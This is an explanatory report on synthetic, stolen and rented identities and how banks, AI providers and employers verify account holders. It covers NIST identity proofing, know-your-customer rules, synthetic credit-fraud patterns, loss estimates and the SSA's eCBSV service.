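# Synthetic identities and verifying who stands behind accounts and remote hires

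## What it means to know who is behind an account

Identity verification means finding out who a customer, user or employee really is. Banks have done it longest, under legal duties known as KYC ("know your customer"). Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models now face much the same problem, as do employers who hire people they will never meet. They want to know whether an account belongs to a real person or company that can be held responsible, but the people they most need to identify have good reason to mislead them.

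In February 2019, Corey Cato kept credit cards in an Atlanta apartment in the names of "Adam M. Lopez" and "Carlos Rivera", who did not exist. His ring had combined made-up names and birth dates with real people's Social Security numbers, including children's, and the banks lost about $1.9 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's August 2022 press release, *Georgia Man Sentenced to Over 7½ Years in Prison*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller whose network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and used them to pass other people's requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* reports that Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong of Maryland showed his own driver's licence and passport in an online interview for a software job in March 2023, and that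 a man in Shenyang, China, then did the job for him.

### Three questions

The bank, the AI company and the employer each lacked a different piece of information. People who talk about "knowing who is behind an account" tend to treat three questions as one: whether there is a real human (existence), whether that human is the person claimed (match), and who controls the account and is responsible for it (control).

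Websites have mostly not checked directly whether an account holder exists. As *Clear Human Web* (2026) points out, they have long checked the client, meaning the browser or program that connects to them, which does not establish that a person is there. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is human and reveals nothing else, so people could prove they are real without being named. But Cato was human, so a test for a human at the keyboard would have let him in as Lopez and again as Rivera. Adler and colleagues address this by having each issuer give a person at most one credential. For a bank or a forum, the useful question is this stricter one, whether each customer on file is a separate living human.

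Match requires more than a real human, since a thief with a stolen passport is real but is not the person he claims to be. A case from Idaho shows that match can fail even when there is clearly a real human whom a court can punish. In May 2026 a jury in Pocatello convicted a man who had used a dead child's identity for 25 years to collect government benefits. He later received a five-year prison sentence, although nobody has found out his real name (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Idaho, 2026).

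Control concerns what can be called the accountable principal, the person or organisation that controls an account and can be made to answer for its use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), drawing on an earlier report about systems of many AI agents, describes current legal doctrine in similar terms, as tracing harm to a principal who has obligations and "against whom recourse can run". In Vong's case, two different men met the two parts of this definition. The man in Shenyang, probably a North Korean, had control, while Vong was within reach of a court and was sentenced to 15 months in prison. The Justice Department's release identifies the man in Shenyang only as "John Doe, aka William James".

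An accountable principal can also be a company, in which case the question becomes which human ultimately owns or controls it (its beneficial owner). An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, fails any test of existence but may still have an accountable principal, who need not be present. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording this as two separate relations. Ownership ties the agent to the human responsible for it, and delegation gives it particular permissions for a set period, which the framework can cut short if the agent misbehaves. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, nobody could register an agent that acts only for itself, and an agent that had lost its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired. The paper leaves open whether the law should ever treat such an agent as a person in its own right.

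### Synthetic, stolen and rented identities

Until 2021 American banks and payment companies had no common definition of the fraud Cato committed, so they counted it differently and often recorded the losses under other categories. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, convened twelve fraud experts to agree on one. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as combining pieces of personally identifiable information to invent "a person or entity", with the aim of gaining money or some other personal benefit dishonestly. The definition is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

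The experts sorted the information used to build a synthetic identity into two classes. Primary elements, such as a name, date of birth or Social Security number, usually single out one individual when combined. Supplemental elements, such as a phone number, email address or trail of online activity, make an identity more believable but cannot establish one alone. The experts also listed what people do with synthetic identities, not all of which is theft in the ordinary sense. Some people want to get away from a bad credit history. Others commit what the group called "fraud for living", in which they seek a job, a flat or an electricity account that they cannot or will not get under their own details, and intend to pay. Others run up debts with no intention of paying, or need cover for another crime such as money laundering. The words "or entity" extend the definition to companies, which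 people can fabricate as readily as borrowers. Cato's ring created shell companies too.

A synthetic identity is a fabricated person or entity made by combining real and invented details. A stolen identity belongs to a real person who does not know that someone else is using it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes disguised remote workers who used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans at more than 100 companies. A rented identity also belongs to a real person, but one who consents to its use, usually for pay. Vong rented his out, which makes him a facilitator, meaning someone who lends an identity, face, address or account to a disguised worker or account holder.

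| | Does it defeat "is there a real human?" | Does it defeat "is it the human claimed?" | Does it defeat "who controls the account and answers for it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic identity | Yes: no such customer exists | Yes: there is nobody to match | Yes: the trail ends at an invented name |
| Stolen identity | No: the victim is real | Yes: an impostor stands in for the victim | Yes: the trail leads to the victim |
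| Rented identity | No: the lender is real | No, if the lender turns up for the check | Yes: the trail leads to the lender, while someone else has control |

The categories in the table can overlap. A synthetic identity built on a child's Social Security number has a victim, and Cato pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft as well as conspiracy. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that suppliers to resellers of AI access send agents to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will complete an identity check in person. Someone who agrees to a face scan for money has, in a sense, rented out their identity, but may not know what account it will open or who will use it.

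When access to an AI model is resold, the reseller controls the account but other people use it. Chinese developers use the term "transfer station" for an unofficial proxy that resells this access and hides who is using it. The proxy may hold accounts under any of the three kinds of identity, and it may also split one ordinary paid subscription among several customers. In every case, Qian notes, the model's provider sees the proxy's internet address and never the user's.

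### How identity proofing works

Identity proofing means establishing that a claimed identity exists and that the applicant is its owner. The usual reference for it in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's guidelines bind other federal agencies, and anyone else may use them. Revision 4 of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced a 2017 text, sets out three steps.

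In the first step, resolution, the checker collects just enough information to pick out one person among everyone the service deals with. There may be thousands of John Smiths, but a birth date, an address and a government number will normally leave only one. The guidelines require a government identifier, such as a passport, licence or Social Security number, and recommend collecting the other details.

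In validation, the checker confirms that the documents are genuine and checks the details against a reliable source, such as the agency that issued the document. The applicant's own knowledge is weak evidence at this point. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* does not accept knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence of identity, which is sensible given how many stolen numbers are in circulation.

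Verification then ties the validated identity to the applicant, often by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph on the document. At lower levels of assurance, the checker may instead send a code to an address or phone number it has already validated. If the checks succeed, the service opens an account and sends a notice to a validated address, so that the identity's real owner may find out if someone else applied.

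A synthetic identity should fail at validation, because the name and birth date attached to the number are not the ones on record. It gets through when the source the checker consults already contains the false combination, and the people who build these identities work mainly to get it there. A stolen identity has accurate details, so it should fail at verification, when the person presenting it is not its owner. NIST also requires a check of death records, which is meant to catch cases like the one in Idaho.

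A rented identity passes all three steps because the evidence is real. Vong's documents were genuine and belonged to the man presenting them. But the employer had two screenshots of its new hire, and according to court records that Fortune reported, authorities believe they show two different people, one of them allegedly the worker in China posing as Vong. The NIST guidelines list seven threats to enrolment, including identity theft, forged documents and synthetic identity fraud. None covers an owner who willingly completes the check and then hands over the account. The closest is social engineering, where an attacker tricks the owner into taking part. This is not exactly an oversight, since the owner really is who he claims to be when he enrols, but it means that successful proofing doesn't establish who controls the account afterwards.

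NIST defines three assurance levels for identity proofing. The lowest requires one piece of evidence and some steps to link it to the applicant, and is meant mainly to stop automated sign-ups and synthetic identities. The middle level requires stronger evidence and a stricter link to the applicant, to guard against forged and stolen documents. The highest requires an in-person session with a trained agent and at least one biometric sample, such as a face image or fingerprint. The guidelines use "person" to mean only human beings, not organisations, so a company that passes as a customer needs some other kind of scrutiny.

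Any identity check can let an impostor through, which is called a false accept, or turn a genuine person away, which is called a false reject. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, software that compares faces produces a score, and someone has to choose the score that counts as a match. A stricter choice stops more impostors but also rejects more honest people whose photographs are old or badly lit.

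The two error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 applicants for an account are impostors, and the check wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine applicants. It accepts 5 impostors and rejects the other 95, along with 198 genuine people. About two in three of the people it rejects are honest, even though the 2% rate looks better than the 5% rate. Something like this happens whenever impostors are rare. NIST accordingly requires a way for rejected applicants to seek redress, and provides for "trusted referees", trained staff who can decide cases such as that of someone whose surname has just changed. Neither rate counts a rented identity as an error, though. On these definitions the man who held up Vong's passport was a correct accept, so even a system with no false accepts would have passed him.

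### What AI changes

AI makes it easier to produce the materials for a false identity. It can generate a face for the identity card, a voice for the phone call, a forged document and a work history of any length, for one persona or for fifty. Fraud used to need more people. Prosecutors allege in the IRS's *Federal grand jury indicts Pittsford father and son* (2026) that two men in New York State and their partners made about 1,072 card applications with synthetic identities between roughly 2012 and July 2024, fewer than a hundred a year, and rented apartments to receive the cards. Adler and colleagues argue that this dependence on human labour limited online deception, and that AI weakens the limit by making false users harder to tell from real ones and by making each additional one less work. Software can now carry on conversations for many personas at once, so a single operator can maintain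 them all. Temoshok and colleagues treat AI as a tool for carrying out or scaling up the threats already on their list, not as a separate threat, so the NIST guidelines contain no special set of controls against it.

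## How synthetic identities are built and used against lenders

A synthetic identity mainly needs a credit file to get past American consumer lenders. A credit file is the borrowing history that companies called credit bureaus keep on each person and sell to lenders. Getting a bureau to open one for an invented borrower is easy.

### The life cycle of a synthetic borrower

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) divides the fraud into five steps. The fraudster first combines a name, a birth date and a Social Security number, some or all of them false. At the time, criminals were selling real Social Security numbers for about $1 each, and a bundle of one person's name, number and account details for about $30.

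The fraudster then applies for credit. The lender asks a credit bureau for the applicant's history, the bureau finds none, and the lender usually rejects the application. But the inquiry causes the bureau to open a file in the invented name. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) traces this to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires the bureau to create a file whether or not anyone has validated the applicant's identity. The next lender will find a file and may take it as a sign that the person exists.

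The third step is to keep applying for credit until a lender approves, sometimes a high-risk lender. The fraudster then makes small purchases and repays them on time, which raises the synthetic identity's credit score and brings higher limits and more accounts. This can go on for months or years. Many fraudsters speed it up by "piggybacking", in which an existing cardholder, often for a fee, adds the synthetic identity to an account as an authorised user so that it gains the account's good credit history. The fraud-detection company ID Analytics estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities were piggybacked. Fraudsters can also piggyback new synthetic identities on established ones.

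In the last step, the "bust-out", the fraudster runs the credit lines up to their limits and disappears. A fraudster can also use up the same credit line twice. In an example from the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), someone who owes $20,000 sends a worthless payment, spends the restored limit before the bank discovers the problem, and leaves owing $40,000. Some fraudsters dispute the debt by claiming to be victims of identity theft, a practice the industry calls "credit washing". If the lender cannot investigate within four days, the bureau must delete the record of the unpaid debt, and the same identity can start borrowing again.

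In 2013, federal prosecutors charged 18 people over a ring that had more than 7,000 synthetic identities, more than 25,000 credit cards and 1,800 mailing addresses, and operated across 28 states and eight countries. The ring set up about 80 sham companies, which charged the cards for goods that did not exist and sent credit bureaus false payment records and backdated account openings. It stole more than $200 million, and some industry experts guessed that the real figure was close to $1 billion.

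Fraudsters also use established identities in other ways. In the Boston Fed's *Synthetic identity fraud*, a 2025 podcast, the payments fraud specialist Mike Timoney describes a large shift during the pandemic to claiming government aid, which people with synthetic identities found easier than getting a credit card. When the aid ended, they began opening bank accounts. An account in an invented name lets them move stolen money without recruiting and paying a "money mule", someone who passes the money through their own account.

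### Why American lenders are exposed

The Social Security Administration (SSA) created its numbers in 1936 to track people's earnings and benefits. A number generally stays the same for life, and companies and other agencies came to use it to identify people for many purposes. The Federal Reserve thinks this reliance on fixed personal details is why synthetic identities are more common in the United States than elsewhere.

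Lenders could once tell from the first three digits of a Social Security number where it had been issued. In June 2011 the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random, to protect them and to make the supply last longer. That made unissued or made-up numbers harder to spot. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities use a number of the randomised kind. LexisNexis, a data company, found that the number of identities appearing in a credit bureau's records for the first time rose by 800% in 2015, while the total number of new identities, from births and immigration, barely changed. The Federal Reserve takes this as a possible sign of more synthetics, though the increase does not show how many of the new files were fake.

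Children's numbers are attractive because nobody is using them. A number issued at birth may sit idle for 14 or 15 years, Timoney notes, and neither the child nor the parents have much reason to look for a credit file. Prisoners, homeless people and the elderly are also unlikely to check. The research firm Javelin estimated that more than a million American children were victims of identity fraud of all kinds in 2017. The Federal Trade Commission received nearly 14,000 reports of identity theft among minors that year, according to a release on PRWeb. The two figures measure different things, but the large gap is consistent with most families not finding out.

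Credit bureaus and lenders generally presume that the first person to borrow under a Social Security number is its owner, so an 18-year-old whose number someone else has already used may have to prove that it is hers when she applies for her first car loan.

The checks that banks must make on new customers may not catch synthetic identities. Federal guidance lets a bank compare the information a customer provides with a credit bureau's record. ProSight, a financial industry association, notes that this can verify the synthetic identity. The fraudster's own earlier applications created the record that the bank is using for the check.

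### Why the losses look like bad debt

People whose cards are stolen notice strange charges and call the bank. With a synthetic borrower, the statements go to an address the fraudster controls, in the name of someone who does not exist. The real owner of the Social Security number receives no bill, so nobody complains. The bank sees only a customer who paid reliably for a year or two and then stopped.

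To a lender, a synthetic identity that stops paying looks much like a customer who has lost their job. Ira Goldman of Auriemma Group, a consulting firm that studied card losses, said the similarities between synthetic identities and customers in hardship made it "extremely difficult" to tell them apart (Frank on Fraud's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Losses Are $6 Billion Annually*). Debt collectors may suspect fraud when they cannot find the borrower, but by then a search will probably cost more than it recovers. The bank drops the matter and records a credit loss, meaning an ordinary unpaid debt.

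According to the Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud*, a bank that recognises the fraud can look for other accounts with the same address, device or number and close them. If the bank mistakes the fraud for an ordinary delinquency, those accounts stay open. It may also use the case to train its fraud-detection software, which then learns to treat the behaviour as innocent. An ordinary delinquency drops off a credit file after seven years, so the identity eventually becomes usable again.

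Many suspected synthetics have not defaulted. TransUnion, another credit bureau, found that lenders had written off fewer than 30% of the likely synthetic accounts on their books. The Federal Reserve considers the rest "sleepers", accounts still building up a good record. Some may be real people whom the software wrongly suspected. When TransUnion later checked its suspects against public records such as vehicle ownership and voter registration, 14.4% turned out to be real (Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data*). That would explain some of the accounts not written off, but probably not most of them.

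### How large the losses are

Published estimates of annual American losses range from under $3 billion to $35 billion. They count different things, and most come from companies that sell fraud detection or identity checks.

Auriemma estimated that synthetic identities cost lenders $6 billion in 2016, making up about 5% of the accounts they wrote off but up to 20% of the money. *The Synthetic Identity Crisis*, by the research firm Datos Insights and the identity-checking company Mitek, gives $2.94 billion for 2025. FiVerity, which sells fraud-detection software, estimated $20 billion for 2020 in *New report reveals $20 billion lost to synthetic identity fraud*, and later $35 billion for 2023. TransUnion's *H1 2025 Omnichannel Fraud Report* (2025) measures lenders' exposure, which is money at risk rather than money lost.

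| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion, 2016 | Auriemma, via Frank on Fraud | Lenders' losses, leaving out store cards and car loans |
| $2.94 billion, 2025 | Datos Insights | Losses on unsecured credit only |
| $20 billion, 2020 | FiVerity | Losses of banks and other financial institutions, estimated from a network that tracks confirmed synthetic identities |
| $35 billion, 2023 | FiVerity, via the Boston Fed | All synthetic identity fraud losses |
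| $3.3 billion, end of 2024 | TransUnion | Exposure on car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans |

Datos has the narrowest definition, covering only unsecured credit, which is lending without collateral, such as credit cards. FinTech Global's *Synthetic identity fraud now a systemic threat in 2026* (2026) notes that the figure leaves out fraud through deposit accounts, cheques and money mules, where Timoney thinks much of the activity has gone. The true total must therefore be higher than $2.94 billion, but this doesn't support the $35 billion figure.

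Much of the gap between Auriemma's and FiVerity's estimates comes from the average loss per case. Auriemma's was about $15,000, which implies around 400,000 cases in 2016. FiVerity's was $90,000, which would imply only about 220,000 in 2020. FiVerity was describing mature identities that held cards, personal loans and vehicle loans together and had an average credit score of 742. The credit bureau Equifax found that 27% of the accounts its own software had flagged became delinquent, with an average write-off of just $886 (BIIA's *Patent-pending analytics for synthetic identity fraud detection*). Loss estimates depend heavily on which accounts a company counts as synthetic.

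FiVerity's $35 billion is also hard to reconcile with TransUnion's exposure figure. If synthetic borrowers had access to about $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, a record at the time, they are unlikely to have taken ten times as much in the previous year. TransUnion cautions in its *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) that the figure covers only certain kinds of credit and that true exposure may be larger. Its software surely misses some fakes too. Still, most of FiVerity's losses would have to fall outside what TransUnion measures. FiVerity's public summary of its *2024 Identity Fraud Report* does not explain how the company arrived at its number.

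The growth rates are also uncertain. Timoney describes losses rising from about $8 billion around 2020 to more than $30 billion a few years later, but FiVerity's own estimate for 2020 was already $20 billion, so part of that rise may come from switching between sources. The Datos report estimates baseline growth of about 16% a year, but its loss figures of $1.8 billion in 2020 and $2.94 billion in 2025 imply about 10%. Its 2020 figure also matches an earlier forecast by Aite Group, another research firm, in a report that TransUnion sponsored.

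Consumer lending losses to synthetic identities of a few billion dollars a year seem reasonably well supported, and lenders have booked an unknown additional amount as bad debt. The Federal Reserve published a common definition of synthetic identity fraud in 2021, but Olson (2026), in *Synthetic 2.0*, a report for Javelin, still lists the lack of standard categories among the reasons that banks underestimate their exposure.

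### What fraud models miss

Conventional fraud models miss 85% to 95% of likely synthetic identities, according to a widely cited statistic from the ID Analytics study *Slipping through the cracks*. Its summary dates from around November 2018, although the Federal Reserve lists the study under 2019. ID Analytics took applicants it had identified as likely synthetics and found that conventional models had rated only 5% to 15% of them as high risk.

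This finding is weaker than it sounds. The models were designed to catch identity theft, where a thief has to spend quickly before the victim notices, and a patient borrower who pays on time doesn't fit that pattern. ID Analytics also decided for itself which applicants were synthetic. Nobody had independently established who was real, so the result measures disagreement between two methods. The company had a commercial interest too, having launched two products for the problem in October 2018 (Help Net Security's *ID Analytics introduces solution to address multifaceted synthetic fraud challenges*).

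The figure is widely repeated but out of date. In October 2021 the ABA Banking Journal quoted FiVerity as saying that financial institutions with older verification systems "are missing" between 85% and 95% of likely synthetic fraud, as if this were a current measurement.

Newer tools seem to do better. The Federal Reserve spoke to a credit union whose machine-learning tool flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests. That is nearly the reverse of the ID Analytics result, but it comes from a single unnamed lender, and the Federal Reserve did not report how many genuine applicants the tool flagged. False flags matter more when fakes are rare. SentiLink, a company that screens applicants for lenders, found synthetic identities in 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts. If 0.5% of applicants were fake, a tool that caught 85% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else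 would flag more than two real people for every fake.

The newer tools look for connections between applicants and gaps in their histories. Several applicants may share a phone number, or dozens of unrelated people may be authorised users on one card. A 40-year-old with a six-month credit file is suspicious, and so is a 50-year-old with an email address that new. Recent immigrants and people just out of prison can have the same gaps, and the Federal Reserve warns against relying on any one of these signs. Timoney says that when banks noticed that synthetic customers had no parents on record, fraudsters began adding parents to the identities.

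### Checking the number with the government

A more direct check is to ask the SSA, which issued the number. The agency had offered this since 2008, but the process needed the customer's handwritten signature and could take days or weeks. A 2018 law required the agency to build an electronic version, and the electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service (eCBSV) began operating in June 2020.

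The lender obtains the customer's consent and submits a name, birth date and Social Security number. The service returns "yes" if all three match the agency's records together and "no" if they do not. With a "no", it now also identifies which item failed to match. The result also shows if the agency has a record of the person's death (Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*). An invented name attached to a child's number should therefore fail at once, however good its credit file, as should a number the agency has never issued.

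eCBSV is voluntary and open only to financial institutions and firms acting for them. According to the Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)*, 21 enrolled organisations made 58 million requests in the 2024 financial year. More than 21 lenders benefit, because companies such as SentiLink run checks for others. The agency charges by volume, from $5,100 a year for up to 10,000 checks to about $5.9 million for up to 200 million. A subscriber that used its whole allowance would pay 51 cents a check in the lowest tier and about 3 cents in the highest. By the end of the 2024 financial year, the service had cost $66.3 million, of which the agency had yet to recover $25.5 million.

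eCBSV cannot tell whether the applicant is the person whose details match. The Social Security Administration's *eCBSV User Agreement* states that a verification "does not provide proof or confirmation of identity". A thief who has someone's real name, number and birth date gets a "yes", and so does a person who has rented out a genuine identity. Experts whom the Federal Reserve interviewed in 2020 expected fraudsters to respond by moving back towards ordinary identity theft, combining a real person's details with the fraudster's own phone number and address.

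Lenders may use the service to check new applications but not to look for synthetic identities among their existing accounts, because the Privacy Act forbids the agency to disclose the information without the customer's prior consent. Phone companies, medical providers and other businesses outside finance cannot use it, and a fraudster can still build up an identity through them. TransUnion's measure of lender exposure reached its record four and a half years after eCBSV began. That does not prove that the service failed, since losses might have been higher without it.

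Honest customers can also get a "no", for example if the agency's records contain an error. The lender is not allowed to tell any customer which item failed, presumably because that would help fraudsters correct their guesses. If the customer confirms that the details were right, the lender can refer them to a local Social Security office to resolve the mismatch (Social Security Administration's *eCBSV Frequently Asked Questions*).

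### What generative AI has changed

According to the Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats*, generative AI can help a fraudster by shuffling stolen names, addresses, birth dates and numbers into many more combinations, submitting applications to several banks, and learning from the rejections. If banks turn down a 70-year-old with a brand-new credit history, the software can change the birth year and try again.

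These statements describe what the technology makes possible. The paper does not measure how much fraud AI has added, and its only loss figure, FiVerity's $35 billion for 2023, does not separate out AI's share. The best-known evidence of an actual effect comes from the survey behind the Datos report, in which 40% of financial institutions said they were already seeing more attacks linked to AI (Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*). This is some evidence, because fraud teams see many applications, but it records their impressions, and they can rarely tell from an application form what software helped to fill it in.

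So far the lending data do not show a surge. TransUnion put American lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026, down from $3.3 billion eighteen months earlier. AI tools improved quickly over that period. Lenders may have become better at stopping fakes, or fraudsters may have moved to products that TransUnion does not count.

Deloitte's *Data point* predicts losses of at least $23 billion by 2030 and suggests that generative AI may "supercharge" identity fraud. That is less than FiVerity's estimate for 2023, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing, and plotting them on one graph would make losses appear to fall. Timoney expects AI to increase fraud in general, but said in the 2025 podcast that he was "not overly concerned" about synthetic identities because he thought banks would catch up by using AI themselves.

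The life cycle of a synthetic identity may limit how much AI can add to credit fraud. Software can manage a thousand accounts at once, but someone still has to make the repayments, and a credit file takes time to age. Opening a bank account requires much less history, so automation may have the most effect there. Timoney says some banks have already shut down online account opening after a sudden flood of applications they knew were fraudulent, though he doesn't say how many involved AI.

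## What know-your-customer rules require of banks and how often they fail

Money laundering means making criminal earnings look legitimate. Since 1970, the Bank Secrecy Act has required American banks to help the government detect it by reporting any cash transaction above $10,000 and keeping records that investigators can use. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, point out that Congress has never raised the threshold, so inflation has brought far more transactions under the rule. They call the law's history since 1970 "a largely one-way ratchet". For example, when customers split large deposits to avoid a report, Congress banned that too. Banks resisted having to look into their customers, but after the attacks of September 2001 Congress imposed those duties with little opposition. The Treasury Department writes the detailed rules, mostly through its Financial Crimes Enforcement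 Network (FinCEN).

### Identifying the customer

The Customer Identification Program rule requires a bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. An American gives a taxpayer number, usually the Social Security number, and a foreigner can give a passport number instead. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, publishes the rule as *Customer identification program requirements for banks*.

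The bank then has to verify these details, but it can do so "within a reasonable time after the account is opened", so a customer may be using the account before anyone has checked them. The bank can choose to examine an unexpired licence or passport, compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's file or a public database, or do both. It need not meet the customer or see a photograph, which helps people who borrow under synthetic identities.

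A bank must be able to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". This standard applies more to the bank's procedures than to their results, so a bank that follows sensible procedures and is fooled has not necessarily broken the rule. The procedures must also cover when to refuse, restrict or close an account, or report the customer, if the bank can't form that belief. The bank has to check customers against government lists of suspected terrorists and keep each customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes.

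### Finding the owner of a company

When the customer is a company, the bank must identify and verify every individual who owns 25% or more of it, plus one individual who controls it, according to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. If five partners own 20% each, none reaches the threshold, so the bank has to identify and verify only one person who controls the company.

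The bank may generally take the company's word for who owns it. It verifies that the named individuals exist and are who they claim to be, but not that they own the company. Someone who pays a cousin to be listed as the owner may well pass this check. Rented identities create the same gap for individual accounts.

Until 2026 a bank had to identify a company's beneficial owners again whenever the company opened another account. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a FinCEN order of 13 February limited this requirement to when the company opens its first account, when the bank later learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN proposed on 17 November to write this change into the rule. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that the proposal would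 also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a beneficial owner's Social Security number, and would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work. FinCEN is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

In the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, Congress tried to create an independent record of company ownership by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The Treasury exempted American companies and American persons through an interim rule in March 2025, then made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already filed (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting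 Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies covered by the law must still report their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change removed a burden from millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. The change also leaves American banks without a federal register to check what American companies tell them about their owners, though banks must still ask.

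The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027 and sets the same rules for banks and many other businesses in all member states. It keeps a 25% ownership test but lets the European Commission lower the threshold for riskier kinds of company. Businesses will have to update customer information at least every five years, or every year for high-risk customers. A companion directive requires the authorities that run ownership registers to verify the entries.

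### Watching the account

After an account opens, a neighbouring rule in the eCFR requires the bank to monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and update customer information where the risk calls for it. In practice, software checks transactions for patterns, such as a new account that receives many small payments and sends the total abroad the same day. A match produces an alert, which an analyst closes or investigates. If the activity still looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, which makes it available to investigators. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from lawsuits over it. Judge and Kashyap write that Congress strengthened both the secrecy and the legal protection after 2001, and that this somewhat reduced privacy.

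A bank also needs a compliance officer, staff training and independent tests of its programme, and federal examiners assess how well these work. FinCEN wants this supervision to focus less on paperwork. Under the April proposal in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency would generally not take enforcement action against a bank with a properly designed programme unless there were significant or systemic failures in running it. Banks would put more effort into high-risk customers and less into others, and FinCEN's director could count the effective use of tools such as AI in their favour.

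### What banks report about identity

The largest count of identity problems comes from reports that banks and other financial firms file. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* covers about 3.8 million of these reports from 2021. Analysts searched the tick-boxes and thousands of free-text entries for signs that someone had exploited an identity check. They found such signs in about 1.6 million reports (42%), which described $212 billion in suspicious activity.

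FinCEN sorted the cases into three groups by how the check had failed. Impersonation means giving false details or claiming to be someone else. Compromise means gaining access with stolen credentials or misusing legitimate access. Circumvention means avoiding verification, for instance by moving money through another person's account or refusing to produce documents.

| Type of failure | Share of reports | Share of money | Average per report |
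|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 69% | 57% | about $118,000 |
| Compromise | 18% | 32% | about $251,000 |
| Circumvention | 13% | 11% | about $121,000 |

These are shares of 2.4 million entries, which is more than the number of reports because FinCEN counted each report once for every kind of activity it mentioned. Compromise causes more damage per report than the other kinds, presumably because thieves who break into an established account find money already in it. Better checks at account opening would do little to prevent these thefts.

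These figures are not a failure rate, because banks report only what they notice. The totals include attempts that banks blocked and leave out successful ones they missed. The sums include payments that never went through, and may count the same money twice, once when it enters an account and again when it leaves. The numbers would also rise if banks became better at spotting false identities.

Banks and others tagged only about 3,000 reports as involving synthetic identities in 2021, covering $182 million, although Datos Insights put lenders' losses from such identities at $1.8 billion the year before. Some of the difference probably comes from cases reported as general fraud, a category that includes bust-outs and had 1.2 million reports, and some from bad debts that banks never reported as fraud.

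Money services businesses transfer money or cash cheques. More than half of their identity-related entries concerned circumvention, compared with about 3% for banks and other deposit-takers. This is partly because they are well placed to notice unregistered competitors who send money on behalf of others. But they are also supervised much more lightly than banks. FinCEN leaves this job to the tax authority, the IRS, and Judge and Kashyap cite reports that IRS supervision is far from effective outside tax matters.

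### The shell-company experiment

Measuring how well an identity check works requires trying to get past it. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did this with corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for other people. A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account, which makes it useful to anyone who wants to hide. One American provider advertised a corporation as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy". The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, requires governments to be able to trace a company to its real owner, so providers must identify their customers.

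*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes more than 7,400 emails sent in 2010 and 2011 to over 3,700 company-formation providers in 182 countries. The researchers wrote as 21 invented consultants with common male names from their supposed home countries. Each consultant wanted a company to limit liability, cut taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers used proxy servers to disguise where the emails came from and waited at least three months before approaching the same provider again. They counted a provider as compliant if it required a certified copy of photo identification, partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary scan, and non-compliant if it asked for no identification.

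About 60% of the approaches to providers got no answer. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,146 of the approaches and found that 22% of the replies offered a company without requiring any identification. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 11 providers before one made such an offer.

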